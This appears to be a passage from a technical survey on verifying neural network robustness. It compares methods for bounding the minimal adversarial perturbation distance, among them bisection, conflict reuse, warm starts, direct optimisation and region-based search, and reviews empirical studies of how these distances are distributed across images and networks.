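Transformers, the architecture behind current language models, are harder to bound because they multiply numbers that both depend on the input. Suppose x and y each lie between 0 and 1. Their product is at most x and at most y, so either can serve as a linear upper bound. When x = 0.9 and y = 0.2, the product is 0.18, so y is a much tighter bound than x.

An earlier verifier, CrownBaF, always uses the same one of the two bounds. Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, use the fact that any weighted average of the two is also a valid bound. They propose two methods:

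- r-BuFFeT picks one of the two bounds for each product by a simple rule.
- o-BuFFeT adjusts the weights by gradient descent until the proof succeeds or the iterations run out.

The search for a certified radius starts at 0.01 and doubles the radius until the proof fails. It then bisects the bracket a fixed number of times and returns the lower end.

The experiments covered ten models that classify film or restaurant reviews as positive or negative. Eight were standard transformers with one, two, three or six layers, and two were versions of TinyBERT, a compact language model with four layers. There were 140 tasks per model, and each changed the embedding of one word, the list of numbers that represents it. The size of the change was its L1 norm.

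With one layer, the new methods did about as well as CrownBaF. With six layers, the certified radius was at best 1.8 times CrownBaF's with r-BuFFeT and 3.6 times with o-BuFFeT. On TinyBERT, the largest factor was about 2.7. o-BuFFeT did worse than CrownBaF on one of the 1,400 tasks, and it was much slower. For the six-layer film-review model, the average search took 11 seconds with CrownBaF, 13 with r-BuFFeT and 974 with o-BuFFeT.

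Liu, Zhang and Zhao compare certified radii only with one another, so their results show which lower bounds are higher but not how far any of them is from ε*. A larger radius also doesn't directly measure resistance to changed wording because, as they point out, a ball around a word's embedding may contain few embeddings of real words.

### Following the gradient to the boundary

A different approach estimates the L2 distance by searching along a single line. Brau, Rossolini and colleagues (2022), in *On the Minimal Adversarial Perturbation for Deep Neural Networks*, start at the input and move in the direction in which the margin falls fastest. They use binary search to find the distance t at which the margin first reaches zero, and each step requires running the network only once. That point is on the boundary, so t is an upper bound on ε*.

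The margin can cross zero several times along the line, so ordinary bisection might find a distant crossing. To avoid this, Brau and colleagues first halve the starting length several times and keep the shortest length whose endpoint has a different label. When there are more than two labels, their more accurate variant searches one line for each rival label and takes the shortest result.

At the point (0.2, 0.4) in the example network, only h1 is active and the margin is 0.6. The margin falls fastest in the direction (1, 1), which reaches the boundary at (0.5, 0.7), so the estimate t is about 0.424. The nearest boundary point is (0.6, 0.4), at a distance of 0.4. The estimate is 6% too high because the boundary bends where h2 becomes active.

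What distinguishes this method from an attack such as DeepFool is a theorem about its error. For any factor ρ between √2 and 2, there is a distance σ such that every input within σ of the boundary satisfies

ε* ≤ t ≤ ρ·ε*.

The lower bound is therefore t/ρ. If t is 0.5 and ρ is 2, the true distance is between 0.25 and 0.5.

The proof bounds two sources of error. The direction followed may differ from the direction to the nearest boundary point by an angle of at most α. The boundary near that point may also curve, but it stays within a flat slab that extends cos(2α)·ε* to either side. The line must travel at most (1 + cos 2α)·ε* perpendicular to the slab to get through it. Its length can be greater by a factor of 1/cos α because it is tilted. The product simplifies to 2 cos α·ε*, so ρ = 2 cos α.

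The theorem needs several conditions:

- The margin has derivatives of every order.
- The boundary lies within a bounded region.
- The gradient of the margin isn't zero anywhere on the boundary.
- The input is within σ of the boundary.

ReLU networks violate the first condition at every point where a unit switches on or off. Brau and colleagues argue that, in practice, one can treat such a network as an approximation of a smooth function. The last condition is a bigger obstacle, because σ depends on the smallest gradient and the largest second derivative of the margin over a region around the boundary, and nobody can compute these for an ordinary deep network. If σ were known, a user could check that t is below it, which would be enough because ε* is never larger than t.

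Brau and colleagues therefore estimated σ from data. They compared t with the distances found by a slow, strong attack on 60% of the test images and recorded the smallest distance at which the ratio exceeded ρ. For ρ = 1.461, the estimated σ was 0.59 on MNIST, 0.08 on Fashion-MNIST, 0.13 on CIFAR-10 and 0.58 on a traffic-sign dataset. The average distances found by the attack were 1.33, 0.42, 0.49 and 2.62, respectively, so the estimated σ covered mainly images unusually close to the boundary.

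They then ran four attacks inside the radius t/ρ, where the theorem would rule out any success. For images within the estimated σ, every attack failed on MNIST and the traffic signs. The attacks succeeded on one image in Fashion-MNIST and one in CIFAR-10, so the lower bound was wrong for those two images. With an estimated σ, t/ρ is a plausible but unproven lower bound, while t remains a valid upper bound.

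t was also a less accurate estimate of the distance than DeepFool's on three of the four datasets. On CIFAR-10 it averaged 1.09, compared with 0.72 for DeepFool and 0.49 for the slow attack.

### Radii from random samples

Sampling works on networks of any size and needs no access to their weights. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ProCerDCL*, use it to test compilers that translate networks into faster code, and one of their experiments searches for a radius. At each radius, they draw random inputs uniformly from the L2 ball and count label changes. The test has three possible answers:

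- YES: at most 1% of the ball changes the label.
- NO: more than 1.5% changes it.
- NONE: the samples don't support either conclusion.

A wrong YES and a wrong NO each have a probability of at most 1%. If exactly 1% of the ball changes the label, 459 random samples are enough to reduce the chance of missing it to just under 1%. Li and colleagues need more samples because they check the evidence repeatedly and stop as soon as it is sufficient, which creates more opportunities for error.

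Their search starts at a radius of 0.1 and doubles it until the answer is no longer YES, then bisects to a resolution of 0.1. On four networks, their fastest version used an average of 83,000 to 130,000 samples per search and took between 0.3 and 6.5 seconds.

A robustness proof excludes every counterexample in the ball, whereas a YES allows up to 1% of the ball to be counterexamples and may itself be wrong. Each test has 99% confidence, but a search may run 22 to 32 tests, which leaves 68% to 78% confidence that none was wrong. Li and colleagues found that dividing the permitted 1% chance of error among the tests restores 99% confidence for the whole search. This took about 1.5 times as many samples and changed the radius by less than 1%.

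In high dimensions, the 1% allowance can make the radius many times larger than ε*. In the earlier example, the input to a linear classifier of 784-pixel images was 0.6 from the boundary. The radius must reach about 7.2, twelve times ε*, before 1% of the L2 ball has a different label. Li and colleagues likewise found radii several times larger than the changes their attacks needed. The two measures gave broadly similar rankings of inputs on most networks, but for two networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, the correlations were between −0.07 and 0.20.

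Binary search is also less reliable here. If a ball contains no counterexamples, neither does any smaller ball inside it, but a smaller ball can contain a larger share of counterexamples. Li and colleagues give a one-dimensional example in which the label changes only at distances between 1 and 2 from the original input. The label changes in half of the ball of radius 2, but in only 5% of the ball of radius 20. At radius 200 the share is 0.5%, so YES would be correct there, although ε* is 1. They therefore report only the largest tested radius that received a YES and make no claim about smaller ones.

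Randomised smoothing uses samples to obtain a stronger guarantee, but for a different classifier. It adds random noise to many copies of an input and outputs the most common label. If one label is common enough, the smoothed classifier's output provably stays the same for every input within a certain radius. The remaining uncertainty is whether the samples estimated the label's frequency correctly. *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* (2026) finds such a radius by bisection, which is valid because the quantities it searches over are monotone. The radius applies only to the smoothed classifier, so it gives no lower bound on ε* for the original network.

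## Reusing work between queries and optimising directly

Plain binary search repeats much of its work. On the example network, the verifier proved robustness at radius 0.5, then at 0.5625 and then at 0.59375, each time splitting on the same two ReLUs and bounding the same cases. Strong and colleagues call binary search naive for this reason. Every combination of ReLU phases that can occur in a small ball can also occur in a larger ball around the same input, so a verifier that starts from scratch at each radius re-examines combinations it has already covered.

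One way to avoid the repetition is to keep binary search but pass information from one query to the next. Another is to drop the yes-or-no question and compute the distance in a single run.

### Conflicts that carry over to smaller radii

When branch and bound proves a positive bound for a combination of phases, no counterexample in the ball has that combination. Elsaleh and colleagues record the combination as a conflict clause and keep it for later queries. In the example network, "h1 inactive and h2 inactive" is a conflict at every radius, because the margin is 1.2 wherever both units are inactive.

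A conflict found at one radius holds at every smaller radius. The verifier has already shown that the larger ball contains no input with those phases and a different label, so the smaller ball inside it contains none either.

The argument fails when the radius increases, because a larger ball contains new inputs. At radius 0.5, "h1 inactive" is a conflict by itself, since the margin is at least 0.2 wherever h1 is inactive. At radius 0.75, the point (0.7, −0.75) has h1 inactive and a margin of −0.25, so it is a counterexample. A verifier that reused the conflict at radius 0.75 would skip this point, and in another network that mistake could produce a false "robust" answer.

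Elsaleh and colleagues added conflict reuse to the verifier Marabou. At each step, a SAT solver, a program for logical formulas like those in 3-SAT, compares the phases fixed so far with the stored conflicts. If the fixed phases include a whole conflict, the verifier drops that part of the search. If they include all but one phase of a conflict, the remaining unit must be in the opposite phase to the one in the conflict. In the example, once the search fixes h1 as inactive, h2 has to be active, which saves a split.

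They tested the method on a fully connected network using 1,000 MNIST test images and a precision of 0.001. The search found the radius within the time limit for 185 images with conflict reuse and 160 without it, so more than 80% remained unsolved either way. Conflict reuse reduced the average time per image from 315.6 to 233.5 seconds.

The order of the queries limits how much binary search can gain from reusing conflicts. After a "robust" answer, all later queries use larger radii, where the conflicts from the completed proof are no longer guaranteed to hold, so the verifier doesn't reuse them. It can reuse conflicts only from queries that ended in a counterexample or a timeout, and those queries stopped before finishing their search. In the experiment, the verifier recorded an average of 107 conflicts per image, but reused conflicts pruned part of the search or fixed a phase only about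 8 times.

Conflict reuse helped more in a test where every query lay inside an earlier one. The verifier halved the input region whenever a query timed out, so each half could reuse all the conflicts from the original region. The average time fell from 84.1 to 43.9 seconds. This test also used a different task, a controller for docking spacecraft, so the nesting may not fully explain why reuse helped more.

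Shorter conflicts would also help, because a conflict with fewer phases rules out more combinations. Elsaleh and colleagues don't remove unnecessary phases from the conflicts they store, and doing so would take extra computation.

### Restarting from an earlier search

A verifier can also save its splits. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (2025) stores the subproblems left at the end of a branch-and-bound search and starts the next, similar query from them. This is safe whether the radius increases or decreases, because the subproblems together cover every combination of phases and the verifier recomputes their bounds.

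On the example network at radius 0.5, branch and bound computed five bounds and ended with three finished parts. Starting from those parts at radius 0.5625, it would need only three bounds, each equal to 0.075, because it would skip the two that were inconclusive the first time. The drawback is that a smaller ball may not need all the old splits.

A mixed-integer solver can sometimes reuse a proof from an earlier query. When both units are active, the proof at radius 0.5 adds 1.2 − 2x1 ≤ 0 to twice x1 ≤ 0.5, which gives the contradiction 1.2 ≤ 1.0. At radius 0.5625, the same weights give 1.2 ≤ 1.125, which is still false, so this case needs no new search. At radius 0.625, they give 1.2 ≤ 1.25, which is true, so the old proof no longer works.

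Bosman and colleagues tested such warm starts with SYMPHONY, an open-source mixed-integer solver that can keep its search tree and the extra constraints it has generated. They paired queries with the same image and network but different radii. In the robust pairs, the smaller radius appears to come first, as in binary search. The opposite order would be pointless because a proof of robustness at the larger radius already covers the smaller one.

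| Network | Answers to the two queries | Pairs | Second query from scratch (s) | Second query with warm start (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mnist-net | Robust, robust | 968 | 538 | 16 |
| mnist-net_256x2 | Robust, robust | 648 | 730 | 83 |
| mnist-net_256x4 | Robust, robust | 164 | 503 | 21 |
| mnist-net_256x2 | Counterexample, counterexample | 120 | 142 | 731 |

Warm starts cut the average time for robust pairs by 89% to 97%, but made the search about five times slower for pairs with counterexamples. This may be because a saved tree helps to rule out every case, whereas a fresh search can stop at the first counterexample it finds.

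Warm starting from the nearest solved radius also resolved 191 queries that had previously timed out. Bosman and colleagues report that warm starts resolved 300 of 474 timed-out queries when those from other images and networks are included, but the figures in their results table add up to only 255.

These gains are relative to a weak baseline. Nobody has compared SYMPHONY with leading mixed-integer solvers on this task. A verifier such as α,β-CROWN might gain much less.

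### Making the distance the objective

A mixed-integer solver can find the distance without searching over radii. Tjeng and colleagues keep the exact encoding of the network, require the label to change, and minimise the size of the change. For L∞, this takes one extra variable, t:

minimise t, subject to −t ≤ x′j − xj ≤ t for every coordinate j,

where x is the original input and x′ the changed one. For L1, each coordinate gets its own variable and the solver minimises their sum. For L2, the objective is a sum of squares, which requires a solver for quadratic programs. None of these versions adds any whole-number variables.

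In the example network, the label changes when h1 + h2 reaches 1.2, and the minimum value of t is exactly 0.6. With more than two labels, the solver can minimise t separately for each rival label and take the smallest result. *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* (2026) computes distances this way to build test queries. The network must be robust at any radius below the computed distance, so a verifier that returns a counterexample there is wrong.

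On small MNIST networks, Tjeng and colleagues computed exact L∞ distances 100 to 1,000 times faster than Reluplex. The Reluplex times came from an earlier paper, so the hardware may have differed, but that is unlikely to explain such a large speedup. Their results for a network with more than 100,000 ReLUs were for fixed-radius queries, which are easier than finding the exact distance.

Direct minimisation is difficult mainly because the radius is unknown at the start, so the limits l and u on each ReLU's input must hold over the whole region that might contain the answer. *FormuEvo* (2026) uses language models to design mixed-integer formulations, and its test problems include finding minimal L1 changes. Its standard formulation computes the limits over all valid images.

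Wide limits make the relaxation much weaker. If the solver searches the ball of radius 1 around (0, 0) in the example network, the triangle relaxation allows both units to output 0.6 at (0, 0), so the relaxed program gives a distance of 0. The relaxed distance would still be 0 if an attack had already reduced the radius to 0.6. At a fixed radius below 0.4, however, the same relaxation proves robustness without any splitting.

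### Pruning with the best distance so far

Strong and colleagues show how to turn a branch-and-bound verifier into an optimiser. For each part of the search, the program computes a lower bound on the distance to a counterexample. When it finds a counterexample, it stores the distance and continues. It then discards any part whose lower bound is at least the smallest distance found so far, because that part can't contain a closer counterexample.

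On the example network, with a starting radius of 1 and triangle bounds, the search goes as follows:

1. With no phases fixed, the lower bound is 0. The program splits on h1.
2. With h1 active, the bound is 0.1. The program splits on h2.
3. With both active, the smallest distance is 0.6, at the real counterexample (0.6, 0). This becomes the best distance so far.
4. With h1 active and h2 inactive, the bound is 0.6, so the program discards this part.
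5. With h1 inactive, the bound is 0.2. The program splits on h2.
6. With h1 inactive and h2 active, the bound is 0.6, and the program discards this part too.
7. With both inactive, the margin is always 1.2, so no counterexample exists.

The distance is therefore exactly 0.6. The program needed only one search, whereas binary search ran six to reach a bracket 1/64 wide.

The program could do better by recomputing the ReLU limits after step 3 for only the ball of radius 0.6, since nothing farther away matters any more. This raises the bound in step 5 from 0.2 to 0.6, so the program can discard that part without splitting it. An attack that found (0.6, 0) beforehand would have the same effect.

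### Expanding outward region by region

*Provable Certificates for Adversarial Examples* (Jordan, Lewis and Dimakis, 2019) presents GeoCert, an algorithm that searches the linear regions of a ReLU network, one for each pattern of phases. GeoCert starts in the region that contains the input and lists the input's distance to each of the region's edges and to any decision boundary inside it. It then repeatedly takes the nearest item on the list. If that item is an edge, GeoCert enters the region on the other side and adds the distances there to the list. If it is a decision boundary, the search ends.

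From the input (−1, 0) in the example network, where both units are inactive, GeoCert proceeds as follows in L∞:

1. The starting region has two edges, both at distance 0.5, and no decision boundary.
2. Across one edge, only h1 is active. The decision boundary in that region is 1.1 away, and the edge where h2 also becomes active is 1.0 away.
3. Across the other edge, only h2 is active, and the distances are the same.
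4. Across the edge at 1.0, both units are active. The decision boundary there is 1.6 away.
5. The nearest item left on the list is a decision boundary at 1.1, so ε* = 1.1.

The distance of the nearest item is always a valid lower bound on ε*, and here it rises from 0.5 to 1.0 to 1.1. GeoCert can therefore stop at any time and still return a proved radius. But when it orders items by distance alone, it must visit every region that the ball of radius ε* reaches into. A second version also accounts for how fast the network's margin can change, so it can postpone directions in which the margin is large.

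Jordan and colleagues compared GeoCert with a mixed-integer solver on two networks that classify handwritten digits as 1s or 7s. Both methods found the same exact distances for 128 images, but the mixed-integer solver was faster. In L∞, it averaged 0.9 seconds compared with GeoCert's 1.3 on the network with 70 hidden units, and 0.7 seconds compared with 4.0 on the network with 40.

On another network, with three hidden layers of 20 units, neither GeoCert nor the mixed-integer solver finished within five minutes, but GeoCert proved larger L2 radii. Its lower bounds on five images ranged from 1.36 to 2.50, compared with 1.0 to 2.0 for the mixed-integer solver. Part of this advantage arose because the mixed-integer solver was run only at radii of 0.5, 1, 2, 4 and so on, so it could not have reported a bound between 2 and 4.

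*Hierarchical Verification for Adversarial Robustness* (Lim, Urtasun and Yumer, 2020) reduces the number of distance calculations with an algorithm called LayerCert. The first hidden layer divides the input space into large regions, and each later layer subdivides them. LayerCert subdivides a large region only when it becomes the nearest one left to examine. If interval bounds show that a large region contains no decision boundary within the current search distance, LayerCert discards the region and all its subdivisions.

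Lim and colleagues prove that, apart from certain ties in distance, the basic version of LayerCert solves no more optimisation problems than GeoCert when both use the same distance ordering. On a network with three hidden layers of 20 units, GeoCert took an average of 212 seconds per image, and its second version took 90 seconds. LayerCert took 23 seconds when it used interval bounds and a starting point computed with CROWN. Lim and colleagues did not compare LayerCert with branch and bound, and the largest network they tested had only 200 hidden units.

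### Bisection against direct optimisation

Strong and colleagues compared three ways to find minimal adversarial changes. MIPVerify is the mixed-integer program of Tjeng and colleagues. MarabouBin runs binary search with Marabou, to a precision of 0.0001. MarabouOpt, Strong and colleagues' extension of Marabou, prunes the search using the best distance found so far. Each method had two hours per query.

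| Queries | Total | Solved by MIPVerify | Solved by MarabouBin | Solved by MarabouOpt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 200 | 61 | 29 | 14 |
| ACAS Xu collision avoidance | 225 | 138 | 123 | 174 |

The MNIST queries used four networks with 10 or 20 layers and at most 800 ReLUs. The goal of each query was to find the smallest L∞ change, up to 0.05, that would produce a chosen wrong label. The ACAS Xu queries minimised the change in one of the network's five inputs at a time, so their distances aren't L∞ distances over all inputs.

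MarabouBin and MarabouOpt share most of their code, so their results give the most direct comparison between bisection and optimisation. MarabouOpt solved 51 more ACAS Xu queries than MarabouBin, but MarabouBin solved about twice as many MNIST queries as MarabouOpt. Strong and colleagues found bisection's successes surprising and did not explain them.

One likely cause is the size of the region each program has to search. MarabouOpt begins with the whole MNIST ball of radius 0.05, where many ReLUs are undecided. MarabouBin begins at 0.025, and if it finds a counterexample there, it never has to search the larger ball. Strong and colleagues chose this starting point because they expected queries over the full region to be slow. MarabouBin can also end a query at the first counterexample, whereas MarabouOpt must then prove that no closer one exists.

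On ACAS Xu, preprocessing seems to have mattered more. MarabouOpt solved many of these queries in around 900 seconds, soon after it finished tightening the ReLU bounds. It does this once for each distance it computes, while a bisection that calls the verifier afresh must repeat the preprocessing for every query. Strong and colleagues also tuned the preprocessing time for each program, so the settings differed slightly.

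No single program solved all the solvable queries. Strong and colleagues also ran 360 queries about extreme network outputs, bringing the total to 785, of which the three programs together solved 522. MIPVerify alone solved 86 of these, MarabouOpt alone solved 36, and MarabouBin alone solved 3. MarabouBin's three were all queries about minimal changes. Someone who needs as many exact distances as possible would have gained far more from running MIPVerify and MarabouOpt side by side than from bisection.

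However, the count of solved queries understates what bisection provides. An unfinished bisection still gives a bracket, which may be narrow enough to use, while MarabouOpt returned only "timeout" when it ran out of time. This limitation comes from the program rather than from direct optimisation, since branch and bound could also report the best distance found so far and the smallest remaining lower bound.

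Bisection has also lasted because it uses only the verifier's answer to each query. Conflict reuse and pruning by distance require changes to a verifier's internal search, and GeoCert and LayerCert depend on the linear regions of the network. The comparison by Strong and colleagues used a version of Marabou that lacked some of its later, tighter bounds, and verifiers have improved greatly since. A user of bisection can switch to a newer verifier without changing the search, but the developers of an integrated optimiser have to build each improvement into it.

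## What measured distances show about attacks, defences and inputs

Researchers usually judge a defence against adversarial examples by attacking it, which can mislead them. By 2018, newer attacks had broken more than half of the defences in papers accepted that year at ICLR, a major machine learning conference. When an attack fails, the defence may have moved the nearest adversarial example farther away, or the attack may have missed it. Carlini and colleagues used proved distances to tell the two cases apart.

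### An attack and a defence on ten digits

Verifiers of the time could handle only a few hundred neurons, so Carlini and colleagues trained a small MNIST classifier with about 20,000 weights and fewer than 100 hidden neurons, which reached 97% accuracy. They also trained a second version with adversarial training. For each of ten test images, they searched for the nearest input classified as each of the nine other labels, a total of 90 searches per network and norm. Each search ran Reluplex, starting from the Carlini-Wagner attack's result.

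The distances below are averages over the searches that finished:

| Network | Norm | Finished | Attack's distance | Proved minimum | Average improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | L∞ | 38 of 90 | 0.042 | 0.038 | 11.6% |
| Adversarial training | L∞ | 81 of 90 | 0.211 | 0.193 | 11.6% |
| Ordinary training | L1 | 6 of 90 | 1.94 | 1.731 | 34.9% |
| Adversarial training | L1 | 64 of 90 | 6.44 | 6.36 | 6.3% |

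In L∞, the attack came within about 12% of the minimum on both networks. Carlini and colleagues disregard the 34.9% figure because only six searches finished. They take the other results as support for the hypothesis that gradient-based attacks are about as good as any attack can be, but the support is weak because the network is so small.

The attack did much worse than its average in many cases, where the nearest adversarial example was 30% or 40% closer than the one it found. If it did badly on an image for one target label, it often did badly for the others too. For the digit 9 on the adversarially trained network, the examples proved to be nearest were between 21% and 47% closer than the attack's. In the worst cases, gradient descent had started by moving away from the nearest adversarial example. A small first step towards that example fixed this, but an attacker doesn't know the direction,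 and random first steps didn't help much.

To judge adversarial training as a defence, Carlini and colleagues compared the 35 L∞ searches that finished on both networks. Training raised the average minimal distance from 0.039 to 0.165, a factor of 4.2. This is an increase of 323%. They also report it as an improvement of 423%, but that figure is the new average as a percentage of the original.

The attack alone would have given almost the same answer, because the distances it found rose from 0.042 to 0.18, a factor of 4.3. The verifier ruled out the possibility that adversarial training had only made adversarial examples harder to find. In those 35 cases, no attack can find an adversarial example that is closer by more than the search's precision. In 7 of the 35, however, the minimal distance fell by an average of 12.8% after adversarial training, so a defence that helps on average can still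 make particular inputs easier to attack.

### Which searches finished

Reluplex finished its searches mainly on inputs where an adversarial example was close. On the ordinary network in L∞, the attack's distance averaged 0.042 for the 38 finished searches and 0.063 for all 90, which implies about 0.078 for the 52 that timed out. The average minimum of 0.038 therefore understates the typical distance on this network.

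This selection probably also inflates the factor of 4.2. Using the same 35 searches for both networks is fairer than comparing 38 with 81, but it still over-represents cases in which the ordinary network's boundary was unusually near. Over all 90 searches, the attack's distances rose from 0.063 to 0.219, a factor of 3.5. If the attack's error was similar on both networks, as it was in the finished searches, 3.5 is a better estimate for the whole set, though unproved.

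Carlini and colleagues also report averages over all 90 searches, counting each unfinished search at its last upper bound. By this measure, the attack was only 6.0% from the minimum on the ordinary network in L∞. The figure is lower because many searches stopped before they could improve on the attack, so it is weak evidence of how good the attack was.

On the adversarially trained network, as on the ordinary one, L1 searches needed more calls than L∞ searches (13 compared with 8) because their average starting distance was larger (8.187 compared with 0.219). The number of calls can't explain why 64 L1 searches finished on one network and only 6 on the other, since both networks needed 13 calls.

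Carlini and colleagues had expected the adversarially trained network to be harder to verify because its distances were larger. To test whether it made less use of its ReLUs, they counted the units that switched phase between each image and its adversarial example. The counts did not differ significantly between the two networks, and the question remained open.

### How distances vary between images

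Ten images are too few to describe a network's robustness. Bosman and colleagues ran k-binary searches on about 100 training and 100 test images for each of twelve MNIST networks.

On training images, the average proved radius ranged from 0.030 for the network "nn" to 0.073 for "relu_4_1024". A network's accuracy was a poor predictor of its average radius. The network "net" was 99.6% accurate and had an average radius of 0.042, while "relu_9_200" was 95.7% accurate and had an average radius of 0.072.

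For 11 of the 12 networks, the distances were consistent with a log-normal distribution, meaning that their logarithms follow a bell curve. Such a distribution has a long tail of large values and none below zero. An earlier study by Liu, Chen and colleagues found roughly normal distributions for some networks, using approximate distances from an incomplete verifier. Bosman and colleagues suggest that the log-normal shape may be related to gradients, which tend to have a similar distribution in ordinary networks, but they don't know how.

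The log-normal distribution passed the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test in 11 of 12 cases, but this is weaker evidence for that shape than it may seem. The test measures the largest vertical gap between the cumulative curves of the data and the proposed distribution, and a pass means only that it detected no difference with about 100 images. When Bosman and colleagues used 400 images on five of the networks, the log-normal fit failed. They attribute this to the test being too strict for large samples of rounded data. Rounding to steps of 0.002 could cause such failures, but a larger sample also makes real differences easier to detect.

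The fit looks especially doubtful for the most fragile images. On "relu_9_200", the distances of the training images averaged 0.072, with a standard deviation of 0.038. A log-normal distribution with these values would put fewer than one image in a million below 0.005. Yet the smallest proved radius among only 95 images was 0.003, and the next radius on the list was 0.005. Unless a failed query made that bound too low, the real distribution has more very fragile images than the fitted curve. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test is insensitive to such errors because a few images at the end of the range barely change the cumulative curve.

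### Training images, test images and other networks

In all twelve networks, Bosman and colleagues found no significant difference between training and test images in their distance to the decision boundary. They conclude that distances measured on one set are representative of the other.

The average distance was lower for the test images than for the training images on ten networks, by at most 0.007, and the same on the other two. This suggests a small difference, but the twelve results aren't independent, because every network was given the same images, and the chosen test images may have been harder. With about 1,000 images of each kind, Bosman, Münz and colleagues, in *A Preliminary Study to Examining Per-Class Performance Bias via Robustness Distributions*, found a significant difference for "net" but not for two other networks. Any effect of training on these distances therefore seems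 small, but 100 images are too few to rule it out.

With the larger sample, the lead of "net" over "relu_4_1024" in robust accuracy at radius 0.012 shrank from seven percentage points to less than one (94.8% against 93.9%). At radius 0.04, "relu_4_1024" was still far ahead, with 71.9% against 40.4%.

An image that is close to one network's boundary tends to be close to another's, but the relationship is loose. Bosman and colleagues ranked the images by distance on each network and compared the rankings with Spearman's correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. The correlation averaged 0.55 for training images and 0.39 for test images. For training images, it ranged from 0.18 to 0.82 between pairs of networks and was highest for two networks of similar design.

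The correlation between distances measured on "relu_9_200" and "relu_3_50" fell from 0.74 on training images to 0.27 on test images, possibly because training on the same images pushes different networks towards similar boundaries around those images. A distance measured on one network is a poor estimate of the distance on another. The nearest adversarial examples for an image also differed between networks, and the networks often gave them different labels.

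### The effect of adversarial training

Bosman and colleagues then measured adversarially trained networks. The training used either PGD or the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), an attack that takes a single step. The results for MNIST test images include a convolutional network, "convMedG", trained with PGD at two radii:

| Network | Training | Accuracy | Average proved radius | Smallest proved radius | Average gap to counterexample |
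|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| nn | Ordinary | 75.7% | 0.031 | 0.001 | 0.002 |
| nn | FGSM | 91.0% | 0.174 | 0.007 | 0.003 |
| nn | PGD | 80.2% | 0.268 | 0.007 | 0.003 |
| relu_4_1024 | Ordinary | 94.1% | 0.073 | 0.005 | 0.003 |
| relu_4_1024 | FGSM | 97.8% | 0.223 | 0.017 | 0.003 |
| relu_4_1024 | PGD | 78.2% | 0.290 | 0.007 | 0.003 |
| convMedG | Ordinary | 98.6% | 0.127 | 0.047 | 0.016 |
| convMedG | PGD, radius 0.1 | 99.1% | 0.133 | 0.059 | 0.053 |
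| convMedG | PGD, radius 0.3 | 98.8% | 0.288 | 0.137 | 0.036 |

On the fully connected networks, adversarial training increased the average distance by a factor of three to nine. The largest factor is for "nn", whose ordinary version was a poor classifier, so some of its gain may come from better training in general. PGD training lowered the accuracy of "relu_4_1024" by about 16 percentage points, but convMedG became slightly more accurate and its average distance more than doubled.

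The most fragile images gained much less than the average image. With PGD, the average for "relu_4_1024" rose from 0.073 to 0.290, but the smallest proved radius rose only from 0.005 to 0.007. An application that depends on being robust on its worst inputs would hardly benefit from the higher average.

For convMedG trained at radius 0.1, the bounds are too wide to establish an improvement. Its average distance is between 0.133, the average proved radius, and 0.186, that radius plus the average gap. This overlaps with the ordinary version's range of 0.127 to 0.143. The true averages could be almost equal, or the trained version's could be nearly 50% larger.

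Adversarial training also changed the shape of the distributions. None of the four adversarially trained versions of "nn" and "relu_4_1024" passed the log-normal test on test images. Convolutional MNIST networks failed it even with ordinary training, so the log-normal finding doesn't extend to MNIST networks in general.

Verification became harder after adversarial training, contrary to the earlier result of Carlini and colleagues. For the network "nn", 69 times as many queries timed out after FGSM training and 59 times as many after PGD training. The two studies searched differently, which may explain part of the disagreement. Bosman and colleagues began every MNIST search on the fully connected networks near radii of 0.13 and 0.27. An ordinary network with distances around 0.03 has many counterexamples at those radii, so the queries are likely to be easy. For an adversarially trained network,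 the same radii can be close to the boundary or require a proof over a large ball. Carlini and colleagues began each search from the distance found by an attack, so the first query was at half that distance for both ordinary and adversarially trained networks.

On CIFAR-10, the results were too loose to use. For the adversarially trained networks, the verifier returned no result at any radius for 47% to 62% of the test images. Convolutional networks for traffic signs had average gaps of up to 0.048, about twelve steps of an 8-bit pixel value, and for some images the largest proved radius was 0. Bosman and colleagues left these networks out of their further analysis. Comparing only the solved images would have repeated the selection problem of the 2017 experiment.

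### Summarising a network from fewer images

Measuring hundreds of distances takes a lot of computation, and a user choosing between networks may want a single number. Kielhöfer, Bosman and colleagues propose using a low quantile of the distances in *Robustness Margin*. With a permitted error of 5%, the robustness margin is the radius at which 95% of correctly classified inputs are still robust. The user chooses an acceptable share of failures instead of a radius, which may be easier for someone who knows the application but not neural network verification.

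The margin can rank networks differently from the average distance. "relu_4_1024" had a much higher average distance than "net", but Kielhöfer and colleagues found that the two networks had equal margins at 5%. The higher average came from images that were already fairly robust.

Kielhöfer and colleagues give two ways to estimate the margin with a confidence interval. The first sorts the measured distances and makes no assumption about their distribution. With 100 images and a permitted error of 5%, the 95% interval runs from the second-smallest distance to the eleventh-smallest. The sample must be large enough to include some of the least robust 5% of images. A sample of 20 has a 36% chance of including none, and then the whole interval lies above the true margin.

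The second method assumes a log-normal distribution and uses the average and standard deviation of the logarithms, so all the images contribute to the estimate, not only the few most fragile. Under this assumption, a network with the average and spread of "relu_9_200" would have a 5% margin of about 0.028.

To compare the methods, Kielhöfer and colleagues measured up to 1,000 distances on each of three MNIST networks and drew random samples of different sizes from these distances. The log-normal method needed about 100 images to identify the more robust of two networks reliably, and the sorting method needed at least 200. The earlier experiments averaged three and a half processor hours per image, so the log-normal method would save about 350 hours per network. When either method erred, the result was usually overlapping intervals rather than a wrong ranking of the networks.

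The method gave accurate margins even for "net_256x4", the one network of the three that had failed the log-normal test. It therefore seems to tolerate some departure from a log-normal distribution when the permitted error is 5%. Smaller permitted errors are riskier because they depend on the extreme end of the distribution, where the fit looks worst. All three networks also had ordinary training. For adversarially trained networks, whose distances often fail the log-normal test, the sorting method is safer, although it takes more computation.

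Checking a sample of inputs can also support claims about unchecked inputs. *Probably Approximately Global Robustness Certification* (2025) derives a guarantee about the whole network from local checks on a sufficiently large sample of points. It determines the sample size using ε-nets, a tool from learning theory. An ε-net is a set of points with at least one point in every sufficiently probable region of a given kind. The local check can be a verifier or an attack, but with an attack, the guarantee covers only failures the attack can find.

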